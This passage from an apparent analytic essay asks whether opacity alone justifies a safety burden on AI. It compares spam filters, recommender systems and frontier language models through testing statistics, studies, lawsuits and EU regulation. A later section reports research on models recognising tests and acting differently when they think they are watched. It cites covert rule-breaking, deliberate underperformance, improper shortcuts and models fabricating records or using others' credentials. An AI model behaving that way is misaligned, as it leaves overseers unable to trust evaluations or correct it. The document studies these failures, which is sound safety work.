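| Can people read the weights? | Yes, one per word | As bare numbers | As bare numbers, though each table row belongs to a known item | As bare numbers |
| Do people understand the mechanism? | Yes | Probably only in outline | Probably only in outline | In outline, with some detail |
| Can people list the possible outputs? | Yes | Yes | Yes, given the current catalogue | No |
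| Can tests sample ordinary use? | Yes | Mostly, until spammers adapt | Yes, by trying the system on users | Only in part |

Being able to read the weights doesn't help much unless people also understand the mechanism. In a recommender's tables, for example, engineers know which video each row belongs to, so a large share of the parameters have labels, unlike most of a language model's. But the labels don't explain what the 512 numbers in each row represent, and they don't make the network that combines those numbers any easier to follow.

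The critics are right about the mechanism of deep networks, the many-layered kind found in all three modern systems. Size may still make some difference, since a Transformer small enough to check every incoming message is presumably easier to study than a frontier model, and researchers might understand it better if they gave it the same attention. But nobody has to understand the mechanism before deploying a filter, and an advocate who thinks frontier models are special because their developers cannot explain them will have trouble explaining why X's ranking model is different.

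A spam filter's possible outputs are easier to know than a frontier model's. Gmail's classifier can label a message as spam or not, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and the rest of the mail system determines what happens to the message. Whatever its weights are, the classifier cannot write an email, let alone break into another computer. An engineer can establish this by reading the few lines of code that use the classifier's output, without understanding the weights. She still can't tell which messages it will misjudge, and some of them may be important.

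A recommender has far more possible outputs than a spam filter, but people can still describe them in advance. A system that picks ten posts, in order, from 10,000 candidates can produce about 10⁴⁰ different feeds, too many to list. Yet every feed consists of posts that were already among the candidates, and the platform can remove a post before the model ranks it. These limits rule out whole classes of behaviour, but they don't determine the consequences, because a great deal can still go wrong through which posts people see and how often.

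A language model builds its output from a fixed vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, so there are some 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of a thousand tokens. A capable model can produce any of an enormous number of *useful* texts, including working programs and instructions that nobody has written before. This ability matters more than the number of possible outputs, since a program that printed random tokens would have just as many and would be harmless. When developers connect the model to a web browser or a command line, some of the useful texts become actions. Developers can restrict the connections, and a model that can only label emails is as confined as any other spam filter, but people mostly want frontier models because they are not confined in this way.

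The network that ranks posts on X is closely related to one that writes text, and there is no obvious reason why its mechanism should be much easier to understand. In the feed, however, it returns only a set of probabilities. The same architecture can therefore be equally opaque in two products even though an engineer can set firm limits on its behaviour in only one of them.

Testing also works better for some of these systems than for others. Suppose a mail provider draws *n* messages at random from ordinary mail and finds that the filter never makes a certain mistake. If the true rate of the mistake were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300,000 messages without the mistake, the provider can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than one message in 100,000. The provider can work this out without knowing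 the filter's weights, but the result applies to future mail only if that mail resembles the sample. Spammers deliberately change their messages to get past the filter, so the provider has to keep testing.

Recommender companies can sample ordinary use more directly by giving the new system to some users and comparing them with the rest, as Zhai and colleagues did. This is about as realistic as a test can be, but the company learns only about the effects it chooses to measure, and it has to expose people to the system to measure them. Results also go out of date, because new posts arrive every minute and the company keeps training the model on what users do.

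It is hard to define a representative sample of a frontier model's use, because people use the same model for homework, legal advice and long programming jobs, and they find new uses after release. A frontier model may also recognise when it is being tested, a problem with no evident counterpart in spam filtering. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's internal states sometimes contained words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests, which suggests that it had recognised them as tests. Removing those representations could reveal malicious behaviour that had been hidden. A clean record on such tests is therefore weaker evidence than the formula for the spam filter implies, since the formula assumes that the model would behave the same way outside the test.

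The argument's first premise, "Nobody can tell by inspecting a trained model what it will do", is ambiguous. It may mean that nobody can work out which output the model will give for each input. That is true of Gmail's classifier and large recommenders as well as frontier models, as the critics' objection requires. It may also mean that nobody can tell what kinds of things the model might do at all. That is true of frontier models, at least once they have access to tools, but false of a spam filter, whose maker can give an inability argument for most serious harms just by pointing to what the program does with a score.

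## Whether a safety burden on filters and recommenders would be absurd

Critics of the argument from opacity assume that nobody would keep spam filters and recommender systems out of use until their makers had shown them to be safe. If people could accept that requirement, the argument would not prove too much. The critics are right about spam filters. Recommenders are a weaker example, because there is some evidence that they do harm and the law already makes the largest platforms report on their risks.

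### What spam filters get wrong

For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) opened 102 Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo accounts in the months before the 2020 US election and signed them up for emails from 236 candidates for president, the Senate and the House. By the end of November the accounts had received 318,108 emails. The researchers left 66 accounts untouched, so the filters had no user behaviour to learn from. In those accounts, Gmail marked 67.6 per cent of Republican emails as spam but only 8.2 per cent of Democratic ones. Outlook marked 95.8 per cent of Democratic emails as spam and 75.4 per cent of Republican ones. Yahoo's rate was also higher for Democratic emails, by 14.2 percentage points.

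Whether these were errors depends on what counts as spam. The accounts had subscribed to all the emails, but Google defines spam as whatever the user does not want, and an untouched account gave the filters no evidence of what its user wanted. The parties might also write different sorts of email, so Iqbal and colleagues compared Republican and Democratic emails that were alike in length, links, capital letters and similar features, and separately compared emails that used similar vocabulary on the same topics. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 percentage points in every comparison. They could not match the emails on how often other people had complained about the sender, and they suggest that the filters may have learned from voters who marked campaign mail as spam. They saw no reason to think that the companies had intended the bias.

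In another group of accounts, the researchers moved everything in the spam folder to the inbox every five days. After five rounds, Gmail marked only 5.3 per cent of Republican emails as spam, and none of the Democratic ones. Outlook's filtering hardly changed. Gmail users can therefore correct most of the problem themselves if they check their spam folders, which most people seldom do.

Nobody knows whether the filters changed any votes. Iqbal and colleagues cite research in which biased search results shifted the preferences of undecided voters by as much as 20 per cent. That finding may not apply to campaign emails, because people consult search results to learn something, while a campaign email often just asks for money.

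The dispute was still going five years later, when Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to Google's parent company, Alphabet, that Gmail might be breaking the law on unfair or deceptive practices. His letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), relied on press reports and on complaints, including one from two Republican campaign committees. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the main press report drew on a memo from Targeted Victory, a firm whose clients include one of those committees. Google replied that its filters apply equally to all senders, whatever their politics, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with "partisan" spam filters*. A federal judge and the Federal Election Commission had already rejected similar complaints, as Brodkin (2025) notes in *FTC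 claims Gmail filtering Republican emails threatens "American freedoms"*.

An engineer could have checked the weight on every Republican phrase in a filter like the one Burrell audited. Outsiders have to argue about Gmail's filter from samples of sorted mail, and even Google's engineers could not rule out a bias by reading the weights. Opacity makes this dispute harder to settle, but it has not led anyone to reverse the burden of proof. Under the legal test that Ferguson sets out, the FTC would have to show that a practice is unfair because it does consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Ferguson warned of a possible investigation but did not ask Google to switch the filter off until it had proved its neutrality.

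### One faulty update

A large provider runs much the same filter for all of its users, so a single mistake could reach every mailbox at once. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware. If a faulty update reduced that to 99 per cent, more than ten times as much would get through. Some recipients would lose money to fraudsters, and an attacker who phished a hospital employee's password could do much more harm.

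The filter could also fail by hiding legitimate mail. Suppose a provider has a billion users who each receive ten wanted messages a day, and for six hours an update sends 1 per cent of those messages to spam. That is 25 million messages, some of which will be job offers or medical results. But the messages are still in the spam folder, and the provider can undo the update once users complain.

A much worse accident happened in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to its threat-detection software and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Like a mail filter, the software separated dangerous activity from harmless activity, but it had deep access to the operating system, while a mail filter only passes a score to the mail system. Engineers diagnosed the fault, which involved a file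 of detection rules and ordinary code that they could read, so opacity was not to blame.

The worst credible failure of a spam filter is therefore a great deal of inconvenience and fraud, with serious harm to a few people. Against this, a rule that kept filters out of use would do harm of its own, because people would receive all the spam. Let *D* be the harm of releasing a bad filter, *W* the harm of withholding a good one, and *p* the probability that a given filter is good. Releasing it does less expected harm than withholding it if

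(1 − *p*)*D* < *pW*, or *p* > *D*/(*D* + *W*)

If withholding a good filter is ten times as bad as releasing a bad one, *p* only has to exceed 1/11, or about 9 per cent. This weighting reverses Blackstone's ratio. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but it is hard to think of plausible values that would justify requiring strong proof before anyone may filter mail.

Demanding some evidence would be less absurd. Iqbal and colleagues want email services to audit their filters for political bias, and a large company could publish one of these audits every year without much trouble. The critics' counterexample works against a rule that keeps a filter switched off until its maker has proved it safe, but not against one that merely requires a one-page report of error rates.

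### Experiments on feeds

A recommender's failures are harder to recognise than a misfiled email. A feed can work as its designers intended and still leave its readers angrier or less healthy, so researchers have to compare people who see different feeds to detect the harm.

The best-known experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months, some saw the usual ranked feed while others saw posts in reverse chronological order. The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they also saw less uncivil language. Yet the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge.

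That is good evidence against large, quick effects on political attitudes. It is weaker evidence about Facebook's normal algorithm. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the ranked feed showed less of it than usual.

Piccardi and colleagues' *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a smaller experiment that changed the ranking in a more targeted way and did find an effect. 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that identified posts expressing any of eight kinds of antidemocratic attitude or partisan hostility and moved them either up or down the feed as the users read. After a week, participants' feelings towards the opposing party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, growing warmer among those who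 had seen fewer such posts and colder among those who had seen more.

Two points is a very small change for one person, and nobody knows how long it lasts. But the change took only a week, and a platform makes the same ranking choices for many millions of people. The experiment suggests that X could make its users slightly less hostile by ranking those posts lower, though it doesn't show that X's feed makes people more hostile than a chronological one would.

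The two findings are compatible, since changing the order of all posts is less targeted than moving the hostile ones. Another experiment on X, published by Germain Gauthier and colleagues in 2026, suggests a further reason for caution about the Facebook result. They assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative views on several subjects, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. People who switched the other way did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people leave a ranked feed, so they could have missed such a lasting effect. But neither switch on X had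 a significant effect on hostility between the parties.

All of these experiments compare individuals on the same platform. If ranking by engagement encourages politicians and newspapers to publish angrier material, both groups will see some of it, and the comparison will not include that part of the effect. A platform's effect on a whole country could be larger than its measured effect on participants, or smaller if people have other sources of news.

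### Myanmar and young users

The most serious accusation against a recommender concerns Myanmar. From August 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The chairman of a United Nations fact-finding mission said the following year that social media had played a "determining role", and in Myanmar social media was mostly Facebook. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya and contributed substantially to the atrocities.

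Facebook acknowledged in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence in Myanmar, but the admission concerns moderation at least as much as ranking. The country's army also ran covert propaganda accounts, and it had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before most people there had internet access. It is unclear how much the recommender contributed, because nobody can test what would have happened in 2017 with a chronological feed. But even a small contribution to mass killing would be far worse than any harm a spam filter could plausibly cause.

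The claims about young people have now reached American juries. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the designs were dangerous and failed to warn of the risks (Duffy 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). The 20-year-old plaintiff said the platforms had hooked her as a child and caused anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. The jury assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and the rest to YouTube. The award was $6 million, including punitive damages. Both companies have appealed.

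The verdict doesn't single out the recommender, because the plaintiff blamed autoplay and constant notifications as well as recommendation algorithms, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). Autoplay is a few lines of ordinary code that starts the next video. Any programmer can understand it, so any harm it may do to children isn't due to opacity.

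Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, describes how such features might work together. The recommender selects posts the user is likely to find rewarding, and infinite scroll removes any natural place to stop. Because the user never knows when the next good post will come, she keeps scrolling, as a gambler keeps playing a slot machine. On this account, the harm comes from the whole service, so a test of the ranking model alone could miss it.

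Later cases have added little evidence either way. More than 3,300 lawsuits by young people and their families are pending in California's state courts, and lawyers use the first few trials to estimate what the others are worth (Cyprus Mail, *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits*, 2026). Two plaintiffs whose cases were due next settled with some companies and dropped their claims against others. The second trial ended in November 2026 when Snap, the last defendant, settled with two teenagers (Novak Jones, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). The next test trials are due to start in March. New Mexico has won larger sums from Meta in court, but over sexual exploitation and data privacy, not addictive ranking.

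One jury's verdict about one woman is weak evidence about the average teenager, and companies can settle lawsuits for reasons other than guilt. Still, it is not absurd to ask whether these systems are safe for children, and the open question is what kind of burden people are prepared to impose.

### The duties recommenders already carry

The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes the most extensive safety burden on recommenders. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Those risks include harm to elections, minors and mental health, and the assessment must cover the design of the platform's recommender systems. The platform must also pay for an independent audit, explain its algorithms to regulators on request and offer at least one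 version of its feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

The European Commission, which enforces these duties against the largest platforms, preliminarily found in February 2026 that TikTok had neither assessed nor reduced the risks of its addictive design. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that the Commission wanted TikTok to change the basic design of the service, including its recommender, and that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook in July, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026).

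The European Commission returned to TikTok's recommender in November. Its complaint in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* is about "rabbit holes", in which the feed supplies more videos about, say, sadness or body image the more a user interacts with them. The Commission thinks this can damage the mental health of minors and vulnerable adults. It can describe this pattern without understanding the ranking model, because the pattern shows up in what users see.

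All of these findings are preliminary. The companies can answer them, and only a final decision can lead to a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Meanwhile the platforms go on operating, sometimes for years. In a parallel case about fraudulent advertising, The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* reports the Commission's view that the risk stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual assessments. In the legal terms used earlier, the platforms carry a burden of production, and the Commission has to make the case that they have broken the law.

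The Act comes closest to the unsafe-until-shown default when a platform wants to launch something new. The platform must assess the risks before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. In 2024 TikTok launched a scheme in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risks. The Commission threatened to suspend the scheme, and TikTok withdrew it. But even here the law required only an assessment, and TikTok would not have needed anyone's approval if it had produced a proper one. The European Parliament tried to go further by listing large platforms' recommenders as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but the final law left them out.

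In the United States, litigation has led to similar obligations. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a settlement with a coalition of 51 attorneys general, without admitting wrongdoing. Reported amounts range from $16.7 billion to $18 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* calculates that Meta would pay between $12.19 billion and $17.21 billion, with much of the difference depending on whether its rivals accept similar terms.

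Under the settlement, Meta must by default limit users under 18 to two hours a day and lock them out between midnight and 6 am, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Agrees To $17 Billion Settlement Over Teen Safety Lawsuit*. It must also offer them a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm. The Georgia Consumer Protection Division (2026) explains that an independent auditor and the states will regularly check whether the new features are in place and working. Meta therefore has to let others gather evidence about safety while Instagram keeps running.

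| Source of the duty | What brings it into play | Who has to make the case | Can the system run in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, as applied to Gmail | Suspected unfair or deceptive practice | The FTC | Yes |
| Los Angeles lawsuits | Injury to a particular user | The injured user | Yes |
| Meta's settlement with the states | Alleged harm to minors | Meta must apply the limits; an auditor and the states check them | Yes, with limits for minors |
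| Digital Services Act | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU | The platform reports on its risks; the Commission must establish a breach | Yes |

None of these duties depends on whether anyone can read the model's weights. A platform with as many users as TikTok would have the same obligations under the Digital Services Act even if it ranked posts with a short, hand-written formula. Gmail surely has enough users in Europe to meet the threshold, but its spam filter is exempt because the Act does not treat email as an online platform, since the sender of an email decides who receives it.

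The Act does respond to opacity in one way, by making platforms explain their algorithms to regulators. That deals mainly with secrecy, because TikTok can tell the Commission only as much about its ranking model as its own engineers understand.

Existing law is also an imperfect guide to what people would find acceptable. Facebook and YouTube had billions of users before anyone wrote these rules, and closing a popular service is much harder than delaying a new one. Legislators starting afresh might be stricter. Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms since December 2025, without waiting for scientists to agree about the harm. But the ban covers only children, and a platform can't avoid it simply by showing that its recommender is safe.

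### How much the spam filter can prove by itself

Critics of the argument from opacity can concede that recommenders should stay out of use until shown to be safe and still reject the argument. Its premises are rules about every opaque system, so one counterexample would refute them. Someone who gives this claim about recommenders a probability of 60 per cent, but the same claim about spam filters only 2 per cent, can give the premises, taken together, at most 2 per cent, because they imply both claims.

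Many people, including Stuart Russell, think recommenders have faced too little scrutiny, so the critics can no longer suggest that the advocate's conclusion is eccentric. An advocate who shares Russell's view can accept that recommenders bear a safety burden and concentrate on answering the objection about spam filters.

The advocate might count a system as opaque only when people can't list the kinds of thing it might do. The filter would then no longer be a counterexample. But a feed wouldn't be opaque either, since it can only show posts that already exist. She would need some other reason for putting a burden on recommenders, and the obvious ones are how many people they reach and what harm they do.

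An advocate could also make the burden lighter. If the maker of any opaque system only had to publish some test results, Google could easily comply for Gmail, and the consequence would no longer be absurd. But few people who worry about frontier models would be satisfied with so light a burden. To demand more of a frontier model than of Gmail's filter, the advocate needs a reason other than opacity, since nobody can read the weights of either.

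## What opacity adds when the possible harm is large

One obvious reason to demand more of a frontier model than of Gmail's spam filter is that the model could do far more harm. Even if that is the premise missing from the argument from opacity, opacity still matters, though less than the argument implies. It removes one way of showing that a system is safe, and the loss matters most where tests cannot make up for it.

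### An unreadable model may still be harmless

Suppose a reviewer learns that nobody can read the weights of a certain model. Let *D* mean that the model is dangerous, *S* that it is safe and *O* that it is opaque. By Bayes' theorem, her odds should change as follows:

P(*D* | *O*) / P(*S* | *O*) = [P(*O* | *D*) / P(*O* | *S*)] × [P(*D*) / P(*S*)]

The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, compares how often dangerous models are opaque with how often safe ones are. Practically all deep networks are opaque, whether they sort holiday photographs or design nerve agents, so the ratio is about 1 and learning that a network is opaque barely changes the odds that it is dangerous.

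The ratio would probably be above 1 if she were comparing trained models with ordinary software. Programmers can find and remove faults in a program they can read, so readable systems may well be safer on average. In that sense Wasil and colleagues can be right to call poor understanding a source of risk. But this doesn't distinguish a frontier model from a modern spam filter, since developers can't repair either by reading the weights.

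Opacity deprives the reviewer of a check that the model might have passed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method of inspection passes 95 per cent of safe models and only 5 per cent of dangerous ones, and that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. A pass would cut that chance to about 0.6 per cent. Without the method it stays at 10 per cent. She can probably accept that if "dangerous" means that the model might lose some mail, but not if it means that the model might help someone start an epidemic. In that case, the missing inspection could have settled the matter.

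### How many tests would replace an inspection

When a system can't be inspected, most of the evidence has to come from tests. The 95 per cent upper limit of about 3/*n* that a mail provider gets from *n* clean messages also applies in other fields. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report that an operation has never gone wrong.

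The bound shows how quickly the need for testing grows with the stakes. As an illustration, suppose that a system's worst failure costs *L* dollars and that its developer wants the expected loss from this failure to stay below one cent per use. The developer runs *n* independent trials, all representative of real use, and sees no failure. The failure rate is then at most about 3/*n* and the expected loss at most 3*L*/*n* dollars, which comes down to one cent when

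*n* = 300*L*

| Cost of the worst failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| $10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 5 weeks |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion | 9,500 years |

All three systems could have the same architecture and be equally opaque. For the $10 system, an hour of testing is at least as useful as reading the weights would be.

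Testing the billion-dollar system is slightly more feasible than it looks. A million copies running in parallel would finish the trials in three and a half days. But the trials would cost $3 billion even at a cent each, and a realistic trial of a model that works for hours on somebody's computer costs much more. People who gain a lot from each use might also accept a larger expected loss. If they accepted a dollar per use, 3 billion trials would be enough. And because 3/*n* is only an upper limit on the failure rate, anyone with other reasons to think the failure is rare needs fewer trials.

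The maker of a spam filter has such grounds in the filter's limited outputs. Engineers who understand how a system works can go further and establish very low failure rates for events they have never seen. Wasil and colleagues mention the American requirement that a reactor design show an expected frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years. To show that through operation alone, engineers would have to run reactors of this design for a total of 30,000 years without damaging a core.

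Designers instead work out which combinations of faults would damage the core. Suppose the core is damaged only if two pumps both fail, and each pump fails less than once in a thousand demands. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail together less than once in a million demands. Testing the pumps separately takes about 6,000 trials in total, while testing them as a pair takes about 3 million. Engineers have to look at the plant to know whether the pumps are independent, since two pumps on the same power cable are not. Nobody knows how to divide a frontier model into parts whose failure rates can be tested separately and combined in this way.

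### When the formula fails

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, points out that the 3/*n* rule requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure. Trials of AI models are often not independent, because testers write many variants of the same few scenarios. If each scenario has *m* variants and the results within a scenario have a correlation of *ρ*, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For example, if 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios with 100 variants each, and *ρ* is 0.5, they count as about 59 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent.

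Failures can also be correlated after release, because all copies of a model have the same weights. An input that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail as well. This doesn't change the average loss per use, but it can concentrate losses in a short period, and a bank that could absorb a thousand losses over ten years may not survive them in one afternoon.

The worst loss may also have no agreed upper limit. Suppose that failures ten times as costly are ten times as rare. Losses between $1 billion and $10 billion then add as much to the expected loss as those between $1 million and $10 million, and so does every larger band. The total therefore depends on the largest loss the calculation includes. Regulators can avoid putting a price on catastrophe by limiting its probability directly, as Wasil and colleagues' risk ceilings do.

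Critics have some reason to be suspicious here, because anyone allowed to assume an unlimited loss can make any amount of testing look inadequate, for a spam filter as much as for a frontier model. It seems fair to ask anyone making the argument from opacity to describe a believable way the system could cause a catastrophe. People have described such scenarios for models that can write working code or help with biology, though they disagree about how likely these are. It is hard to think of one for a program that labels email.

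### Models that recognise tests

Trials must also resemble real use, and language models are getting better at telling the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of ordinary chats and coding sessions. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each beat their predecessors. Because the models were asked to make this judgement, the results don't show whether they would make it unprompted or act on it.

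A model may also notice a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six smaller models whose weights are public. They compared each model's internal states after prompts announcing a real user and prompts announcing an AI evaluator, and used the difference to sort other prompts. In every model, at least one layer separated test questions from real conversations with a score above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it had noticed. The internal measure predicted what the models said about tests hardly better than a random direction did, so it may partly pick up differences in style between benchmark questions and chat. Even so, a tester can't safely conclude that a model is unaware of a test just because it doesn't mention it.

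In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published the best-known evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. They trained models to avoid covert misbehaviour, such as secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose, and the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also recognised tests more often. Hobbhahn (2025) explains in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert behaviour increased when this awareness was removed and decreased when it was added. The tests may therefore have overstated the improvement, and nobody knows by how much.

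Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, puts awareness of being tested at 20.6 per cent in experimental models and at only 1 to 2 per cent in Anthropic's older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li and colleagues, however, cite an Apollo finding that the same Claude model reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of some runs. The rates evidently depend heavily on the test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether models behave as their developers intend.

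OpenAI has since found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the test covered whether models heed warnings, that the real cases came from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool, and that the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

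The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it. When they guessed the purpose correctly, they succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. In other runs they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, presumably treated the warnings as a trick, and succeeded 22.8 per cent of the time. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were in a test, it made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases and real cases match only approximately, and the study covered only six models. But it shows that recognizing a test can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is.

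The evidence for the newest models is thinner. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which peralice calls very tentative. One line telling Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that an exercise belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the rate at which it took an improper shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own audit of the related Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess another frontier model's alignment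 because the model talked about being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

This is a bigger problem for the formula than a shortage of trials. In Wasil and colleagues' example, one model is obedient and the other obeys only when it thinks someone is watching. If both recognise every test, both will pass every test, so a clean record has a likelihood ratio of 1, just as opacity does. Only evidence from inside the models, or from their behaviour when they believe nobody is testing them, could distinguish them.

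Testers can try to make tests more realistic by removing identifying details from real conversations and replaying them with the new model, a method OpenAI researchers described in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that more capable models are better at spotting artificial settings. According to Infobae, OpenAI also warns that a model can recognize even a replay as artificial if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

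OpenAI also gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, the agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Such a search can find failures that random sampling would miss. If it finds none, though, the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply, because the agents did not draw a random sample.

### Other candidates for the missing premise

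Frontier models could do more harm than spam filters, and those with tools can also take more kinds of action than anyone can list. This wide range matters when some of the actions would be disastrous and the system might take them without anyone asking. Range alone is not a reason to presume a system unsafe, since an ordinary laptop can run any program anyone writes and nobody presumes laptops unsafe.

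Generality is mainly a problem for testing, because it leaves no obvious population of uses to sample. It is an unreliable sign of danger. A model that only designs proteins could help someone make a toxin, while a small chatbot that takes questions on any topic but answers them poorly is mostly harmless.

The best reason to demand evidence before release is that some harms can't be undone. A mail provider can reverse most of its mistakes, so it can learn from them after release. But nobody can recall an engineered virus, or a file of weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Small harms can be permanent too, as when a filter hides a party invitation until the day after the party.

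Barnett and Thiergart observe that evaluators have no record of accurately forecasting future models' abilities, and may see few more generations of models before dangerous ones arrive. New algorithms could also make an old record a poor guide. A new spam filter has no record either, but its maker can get one in an afternoon. Even after ten million harmless conversations, the upper limit on a frontier model's failure rate is still about three in ten million. That is reassuring if a failure means a rude answer, but much less so if it could mean an epidemic.

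None of these conditions seems to justify a safety burden unless the possible harm is severe. They explain why some kind of evidence is missing. The advocate's second premise is that a system nobody can check by inspection earns no presumption of safety. She could therefore replace it with the narrower premise that a system that could cause severe and irreversible harm earns no such presumption unless someone can rule out the harm by limiting what the system can do, testing it or inspecting it. A spam filter keeps the presumption because its outputs are limited. For a frontier model with tools, all three methods may fail, and inspection would fail because the model is opaque.

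### Employees, medicines and supplements

Employers hire people whose brains nobody can read. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. People can give reasons for what they do, but those reasons may be guesses made afterwards. If opacity alone justified treating a system as unsafe until shown to be safe, employers would need a safety case for every person they hire, even for low-risk work such as a job in a bakery.

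Some employees do have to show that they are safe. Airline pilots and surgeons need licences, and armed forces don't let anyone handle a nuclear weapon alone. These people's brains are no harder to read than a baker's, so the reason for the stricter requirements has to be the harm they could do.

But an employer knows much more about a new employee than a developer knows about a new model. She has dealt with people all her life, and knows roughly what they want and what deters them. A dishonest employee works at human speed, fears prison and can't copy himself. He may behave better during an inspection, as models sometimes do when they are tested, but his colleagues see him the rest of the time. The comparison refutes the claim that opacity alone is enough, but it doesn't show that frontier models deserve the same trust as people.

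Medicines are a closer match in one respect, because regulators have had to decide what to do about unknown mechanisms. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and that it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. He concludes that, in medicine, careful validation of an AI system's accuracy should matter more than whether anyone can explain the system.

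In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted its evidence of safety and effectiveness. The rule for supplements is nearly the opposite. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 lets companies sell most of them without approval, although some new ingredients require advance notice. To remove a supplement as unsafe, the government has to prove its case. St John's wort, a herb that many people take for low mood, falls under this rule. Its mechanism is uncertain, and it can make contraceptive pills less effective.

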